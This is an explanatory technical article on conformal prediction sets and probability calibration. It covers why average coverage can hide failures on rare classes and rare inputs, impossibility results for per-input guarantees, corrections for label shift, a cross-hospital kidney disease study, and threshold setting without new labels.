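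The guarantee is also limited to the level the developer chose. Suppose a classifier gives every photograph the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the true ones are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The conformal set at the 90% level contains the first two labels, whose predicted total is already 0.9, so the method leaves the probabilities unchanged. At the 70% level, the cumulative rule then returns only the first label, which is right 50% of the time. The method has one temperature per input, so it can satisfy only one condition per input, which here is the one at 90%.

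Kazantsev and colleagues explain that sets with exact coverage for a particular input at every level would determine that input's class probabilities. For example, if impala alone covers 60% for a murky antelope photograph and impala with gazelle covers 90%, gazelle must have a probability of 30%. But conformal prediction only guarantees coverage on average over inputs, so the method has the same limitation.

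At the 90% level, the method gives the top label a probability of 0.9 whenever the conformal set contains only that label, so photographs with top probabilities of 0.99 and 0.91 both end up at 0.9. If the original probabilities were correct, the correction has made the first photograph's probability less accurate and erased the difference between the two. At the 99% level, both photographs would get 0.99. For an accurate classifier, most sets may have one label, so the choice of α determines many of the probabilities users see.

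Someone who only wants 90% sets gains nothing from the corrected vector beyond the conformal sets it came from. The vector is useful for systems that take probabilities as input and build their own cumulative sets from them. The method also works well with many labels, because it fits a single threshold instead of a separate correction for each label. In simulations with known true probabilities, it was the only correction tested whose coverage stayed equally close to the nominal level as the number of labels grew. Kazantsev and colleagues have published their code.

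## For whom do the sets fail, and what happens when the data change?

Prediction sets with 90% coverage overall can miss almost every member of a rare class. A single threshold tends to cover common classes more often than rare ones, and in one collection of drug candidates the resulting sets left out the label "toxic" for 96% of the toxic compounds. The 90% coverage also holds only for data like those used to set the threshold. If class frequencies change, calibrated probabilities and conformal thresholds can both become wrong, and the standard correction for the probabilities works only if they were calibrated before the change.

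### Overall coverage is a weighted average

The class coverage of label k is the share of inputs truly belonging to class k whose sets include k. If class k makes up a share $\pi_k$ of all inputs, then

$$P(Y \in C(X)) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, P(k \in C(X) \mid Y = k).$$

A class that makes up 2% of the inputs contributes at most 2 percentage points to overall coverage. If the sets cover only 20% of that class, they can still reach 90% overall by covering 91.4% of the other inputs.

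With two classes and overall coverage of exactly 1−α, the formula becomes

$$(1-\alpha) - \text{rare coverage} = \frac{\pi_{\text{common}}}{\pi_{\text{rare}}}\,\big(\text{common coverage} - (1-\alpha)\big).$$

Suppose overall coverage equals the nominal 90% and the common class is nine times as frequent as the rare one. If the common class has 98% coverage, 8 points above the nominal level, the rare class has 18% coverage, 72 points below it.

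Calibration doesn't prevent this. The earlier predictor that gave every photograph the overall label frequencies was fully calibrated, but its 90% sets missed every hartebeest.

### Toxic compounds that the sets leave out

In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) measured class coverage on four public collections of molecules, each with two labels. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on half of each collection. They used another quarter to set a LAC threshold at the 90% level and tested on the last quarter. The table gives averages over ten random splits.

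| Collection | Share of rare class | Rare coverage, one threshold | Labels per set | Rare coverage, threshold per class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (blocks an enzyme) | 46% | 89.4% | 1.23 | 89.3% | 1.23 |
| BBBP (enters the brain) | 23% | 64.8% | 1.05 | 90.3% | 1.26 |
| Tox21 (triggers a stress response) | 16% | 38.9% | 1.12 | 89.4% | 1.49 |
| ClinTox (toxic in clinical trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 0.99 | 94.6% | 1.75 |

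Overall coverage on BBBP was 90.2%, so a developer who checked only the average would have found nothing wrong. The random forest's ECE was also low, at 4.1 points. On Tox21, coverage of the rare class was 51.1 points below the nominal level, almost the largest shortfall possible with 90% average coverage. The common class is 5.18 times as frequent as the rare one, and its coverage can be at most 10 points above the nominal level, so the rare class's coverage can be at most 51.8 points below it.

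The problem extended beyond random forests and LAC. On BBBP, coverage of the rare label was 63.3% with a neural network that reads the molecule as a graph, 72.4% with a language model trained on chemical formulas, and 74.6% with the random forest and APS. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov attribute the language model's better result to better calibration on rare labels, but they don't compare the three models' calibration class by class. Temperature scaling would not have helped, because with only two labels it keeps the LAC scores in the same order and so leaves the sets unchanged.

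A separate threshold for each class does help. The developer computes the threshold for "toxic" from the held-out toxic compounds alone, and the usual rank argument guarantees 90% coverage within that class. With few examples, rounding can raise coverage noticeably above 90%. A quarter of ClinTox contains about 28 toxic compounds, so the threshold is the 27th smallest of 28 scores and expected coverage is 27/29, or 93%. Rounding therefore explains most of the overshoot to 94.6%.

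Separate thresholds make results worse mainly for the common class. On BBBP, its coverage fell from 98.1% to 89.6%. Both methods miss about 10% of all compounds, so the separate thresholds mainly move misses from the rare class to the common one. They also produce more sets with both labels, which don't identify a class. The sets averaged 1.26 labels, so at least 26% of them contained both. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov describe this increase as concentrated on the hard class, but they also report that 87% of the rare compounds still got a single label. The common compounds must therefore have averaged at least 1.3 labels.

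This affects their estimate of the benefit. They award 1 point for a correct single label, subtract 5 for a wrong one, and subtract 0.5 for a laboratory test when the set has both labels. For 1,000 rare compounds, separate thresholds raise the total from −1,337 to +220. But for 1,000 compounds in the natural mix, the same scoring gives about +340 with one threshold and about zero with separate thresholds, assuming no set is empty. Separate thresholds are worthwhile when missing a rare compound is worse than missing a common one, as it often is in a search for toxic drugs.

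### A threshold for each of a thousand species

When each class has its own threshold, a 90% coverage target forces the label of any class with fewer than nine held-out examples into every set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* reports the effect on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs with 1,081 species, many of them rare. A single threshold for all species gave sets averaging 1.57 labels, but coverage was 50% or lower for 421 species. With a threshold for each species, none had coverage that low, but the sets averaged 780 labels.

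Two compromises did much better than either extreme. The first aims at the average of the class coverages, counting every species equally. Including label k for input x raises this average in proportion to

$$\frac{P(Y = k \mid X = x)}{\pi_k},$$

and costs one place in the set, so the best sets of a given average size include the labels with the highest ratios. A common species with a probability of 0.3 and a prevalence of 10% has a ratio of 3. A rare one with a probability of 0.02 and a prevalence of 0.01% has a ratio of 200, so it enters first. Using the classifier's estimates in this ratio and one conformal threshold, the method averaged 2.57 labels and reduced the number of poorly covered species from 421 to 180.

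This score depends heavily on small probabilities. If the classifier had given the rare species 0.0002 instead of 0.02, its ratio would have been 2, below that of the common species. Overall coverage would still be valid because the threshold is conformal, but errors in the small probabilities would determine which rare species the sets miss.

The second compromise mixes each species' own threshold with the common threshold. Weighting them 99% and 1% reduced the average set from 780 labels to 7.6. This method guarantees only 80% overall coverage when the nominal level is 90%, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

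The counts of poorly covered species are rough because 69% of species in the Pl@ntNet test data have fewer than ten photographs. For a species with one photograph, the measured coverage can only be 0% or 100%.

Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, change the probabilities instead of the thresholds. They group inputs that a neural network represents similarly, count how often each label occurs in each group, and mix these frequencies with the classifier's own probabilities. They then build the sets using a conformal threshold computed from separate examples. In 15 of 16 comparisons on images and text, this method brought the largest share of classes up to the target coverage. The method guarantees only average coverage, but they prove local coverage for APS under the further assumption that the mixed probabilities equal the true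 ones for every input.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Setting thresholds for ever smaller groups can't produce a useful guarantee for each individual input, because a photograph's exact pixels almost never occur twice.

Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every input, whatever the source of the data. The held-out examples don't include the new photograph, so they can't rule out that this photograph, and a tiny group of others around it, always show hartebeests. In that case, the set would have to include hartebeest 90% of the time. The held-out data would look the same if the photograph showed an impala, so the method has to include hartebeest just as often then. The same applies to every other label, so with 1,000 labels the sets must contain at least 900 on average, which is no better than conformal sets built from random scores.

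*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) presents the version of the impossibility result for numerical outcomes, which earlier researchers had proved. In this version, the prediction interval must have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring. Inputs with a positive probability of recurring are exempt, which matters for simple data. For example, a form with five yes-or-no questions has only 32 possible sets of answers, so a developer can set a threshold for each. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility again by treating conformal prediction as a statistical test.

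Barber and colleagues then ask for less: coverage of at least 1−α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. A simple way to achieve this is to require overall coverage of 1−αδ. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, that means 99% overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of it. Raising the overall coverage this way makes the sets much larger, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is hard to meet because "every group" includes the group of exactly those inputs that the sets will miss.

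Useful guarantees are still possible for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can set a threshold for each, just as for classes. Barber and colleagues also modify split conformal prediction to cover a restricted family of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. A richer family requires larger prediction sets. For streaming data, the events of Noarov and colleagues serve the same purpose.

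If nobody knows which groups matter, a developer can look for signs that the classifier is wrong. Kaur and colleagues consider a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of cases and hard in the rest. Sets that cover all the easy cases and none of the hard ones are valid at the 90% level, but they fail where a doctor most needs them. In image classifiers that had undergone temperature scaling, Kaur and colleagues found that coverage still fell as confidence rose when the top label was wrong.

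One method aims for the nominal coverage within ranges of the classifier's confidence and a trust score. The trust score is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class. A low score suggests that the prediction is wrong. On photographs of skin conditions, the method improved coverage across skin types without using any patient's skin type.

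### When class frequencies change

Calibrated probabilities match the class frequencies in a particular population, and a conformal threshold is set by ranking examples from a particular population. In a different population, the probabilities may be miscalibrated and the prediction sets may miss their target coverage.

Coverage can fall when the mix of inputs changes. In the earlier example with equal numbers of murky and clear photographs, a fixed threshold covered 60% of the murky ones and all of the clear ones, or 80% overall. If murky photographs become 90% of the total, coverage falls to 64%. The cumulative rule with the true probabilities covers at least 80% of each kind, and therefore at least 80% of any mix. Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee this, because they may match the true probabilities only on average over inputs that differ from one another.

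Label shift is another kind of change, in which class frequencies change but the inputs within each class look the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a calibrated classifier gives half of the inputs the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). At the 90% level, the cumulative rule returns one label for each input, and that label is correct 90% of the time.

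Now class 1 falls to 10% of the inputs and class 2 rises to 90%. The weight of a class is its new frequency divided by its old one, so $w_1 = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. By Bayes' rule, the corrected probabilities are

$$p_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_k\, p_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, p_j}.$$

For an input with predicted probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so the corrected probabilities are (0.5, 0.5). The unchanged set {1} now contains the true label for only half of these inputs. With the corrected probabilities, the cumulative rule returns both labels.

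Overall coverage is still exactly 90%, so it doesn't show this failure either. Inputs with the original vector (0.9, 0.1) now make up only 18% of the total, and the unchanged sets cover 98.8% of the other 82%. Label shift doesn't change the coverage within each class, and in this example the sets cover 90% of each class, so they cover 90% of any mix of the two.

When coverage differs between classes, label shift changes the average coverage. The BBBP sets built with a single threshold for both classes covered 98.1% of the common class and 64.8% of the rare one. If the two classes swapped frequencies, overall coverage would fall from 90% to about 73%.

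### Here the probabilities have to be calibrated

The correction formula's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that go into it. Suppose class 1 actually occurred in 98% of the inputs assigned probabilities (0.9, 0.1), so the original probability was 8 points too low. After the change, its true frequency among these inputs is 84%, but the formula gives 50%, so the error grows from 8 points to 34.

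Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove a limit on this growth for probabilities that a developer has estimated in bins. If $\hat w_k$ are the estimated weights and κ is the largest true weight divided by the smallest nonzero one, then

$$\text{new error} \;\le\; 2\kappa \times \text{old error} \;+\; \frac{2\max_k |\hat w_k - w_k|}{\min_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

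where each error is the sum of the absolute errors over all labels. In the example κ is 9, so the limit allows an error to grow 18-fold. The actual growth was about fourfold, but even that makes a small calibration error serious.

With more than two labels, the formula requires full calibration. Class-wise calibration isn't enough, because the denominator uses the whole probability vector, and inputs with the same probability for one label can have different probabilities for the others.

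The developer also needs the weights, and can estimate them without new labels. In the example, the top label was right for 90% of the old inputs in each class. If the top label is class 1 for 18% of the new inputs, the new share s of class 1 must satisfy 0.9s + 0.1(1−s) = 0.18, which gives s = 0.1. This method requires only the classifier's error rates on the old data. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that an alternative based on maximum likelihood tends to work better in practice, but that its theory requires full calibration.

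Conformal prediction can adjust to label shift without calibrated probabilities. When Podkopaev and Ramdas compute the threshold, they weight each held-out example by the weight of its class, so an example of class 2 here counts nine times as much as one of class 1. This guarantees average coverage for any classifier if the true weights are known, but with estimated weights the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and under some further conditions. In their simulations and in tests on wine ratings, the uncorrected sets fell short of 90% coverage and the weighted ones came close. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports the same pattern for numerical predictions.

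Setting a separate threshold for each class makes the weights unnecessary. It gives every class the nominal coverage, so overall coverage holds however the class frequencies change. As before, the sets are larger, and the method requires enough held-out examples of every class.

### Kidney disease in two hospitals

Real changes in the data often affect more than class frequencies. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 279 patients at a hospital in India. Eniolade used another 60 patients to set LAC thresholds at the 90% level and 61 for testing, then applied the same thresholds to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

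| Classifier | Coverage, India | Coverage, Boston | Labels per set, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 0.99 |

The samples are small, but chance can't explain a fall this large. With 97 patients, a coverage of 22% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

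Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of those in Boston. Eniolade calls this difference the most direct cause of the calibration errors, but it can't be the main cause of the lost coverage. The random forest's sets missed two of the 61 Indian test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy patients, coverage was 91% for healthy patients and 100% for those with the disease. At Boston's disease rate, these class coverages would still give an overall coverage of 93%.

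The relation between the measurements and the disease must therefore have changed as well. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. All five classifiers ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance would. Logistic regression gave every patient a single label and covered 23.7% of them. That is exactly the share of patients with the disease, so it would get the same coverage by calling everyone ill. Neither corrections for label shift nor separate thresholds for each class can correct for a change in the relation between measurements and disease. Eniolade presents the Boston data as a stress test, and they are a poor basis for estimating how such classifiers would do in a hospital that records all 24 measurements.

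Chance could explain why logistic regression covered only 49 of 61 test patients (80.3%) in the Indian data. Eniolade considers this result consistent with miscalibrated probabilities undermining the scores, but the conformal guarantee holds for any fixed classifier, however badly calibrated. With 60 patients held out to set the threshold, the expected coverage is 55/61, or 90.2%. Because the threshold and the test both depend on small samples, a valid method would still cover 49 or fewer in about 6% of repeats. One such result among the study's five classifiers is not very surprising.

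The procedure may also contain an error. Eniolade describes the score as one minus the probability of the most likely class, while LAC uses one minus the probability of the true class. If the program had used the most likely class for the held-out patients, the guarantee would not apply. But the study used a standard software library, so the description may just be imprecise.

### Setting thresholds without new labels

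Developers often have many new inputs but few new labels. They could let the classifier label the new inputs and compute a conformal threshold from those labels. This usually gives too little coverage, as Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, because the classifier's top label always has the best score, which makes the threshold too strict. Their score compares a label's raw score with that of its strongest competitor. Ties aside, the threshold then allows at most one label per set, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

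Their remedy keeps the top label when the classifier is confident and otherwise replaces it with a random one. Random labels tend to have worse scores, which loosens the threshold. They use labelled data from the original source to choose how much uncertainty triggers a random label. The table shows coverage at the 80% level after they altered the images and added noise, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

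| Images and noise level | Old threshold | Classifier's own labels | Partly random labels | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% (0.9) | 49.5% (0.8) | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% (0.8) | 29.1% (0.8) | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% (4.5) | 42.0% (0.8) | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |
| Handwritten digits, 2.0 | 23.9% (0.4) | 33.4% (0.8) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |

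On CIFAR-100, using the classifier's own labels was much worse than keeping the old threshold. Partly random labels improved coverage in every row, but the result was sometimes far above or far below the target. Without new labels, a developer can't tell whether coverage is too high or too low. Siahkali and colleagues prove a lower limit on coverage, but this limit falls as the classifier's error or the size of the shift grows, so it doesn't guarantee the nominal level. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives limits on the coverage lost to a shift and uses unlabelled inputs to reduce the loss.

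Methods have to assume something about how the data change. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that old labelled data and unlimited new inputs can't in general determine useful thresholds for each class. Suppose a reserve's new photographs include many taken at night, when the classifier gives gazelle a low probability. The unlabelled photographs would be the same whether the animals were gazelles or hartebeests. A method that must cover gazelles in either case has to include gazelle in many night-time sets, which makes those sets needlessly large if the animals are hartebeests.

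New labels settle the question, but thresholds for every class take many of them. Han and colleagues give a procedure that secures the nominal coverage in all K classes at once with probability 1−δ. To produce a finite threshold for a class, it needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

new labelled examples of that class. At the 90% level with δ = 0.05, this is 57 examples per class for ten classes and 101 per class for 1,000 classes, or 101,000 in total. These are minimums, and halving the error allowed in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

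Average coverage on the new data requires far fewer labels, since a few hundred are enough to set a single conformal threshold. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses some of the new labels to train a second model that predicts where the old classifier fails. It adjusts the old probabilities accordingly and sets the threshold with the remaining labels. The guarantee is still only for the average, but in experiments the adjustment substantially improved coverage of the harder inputs.
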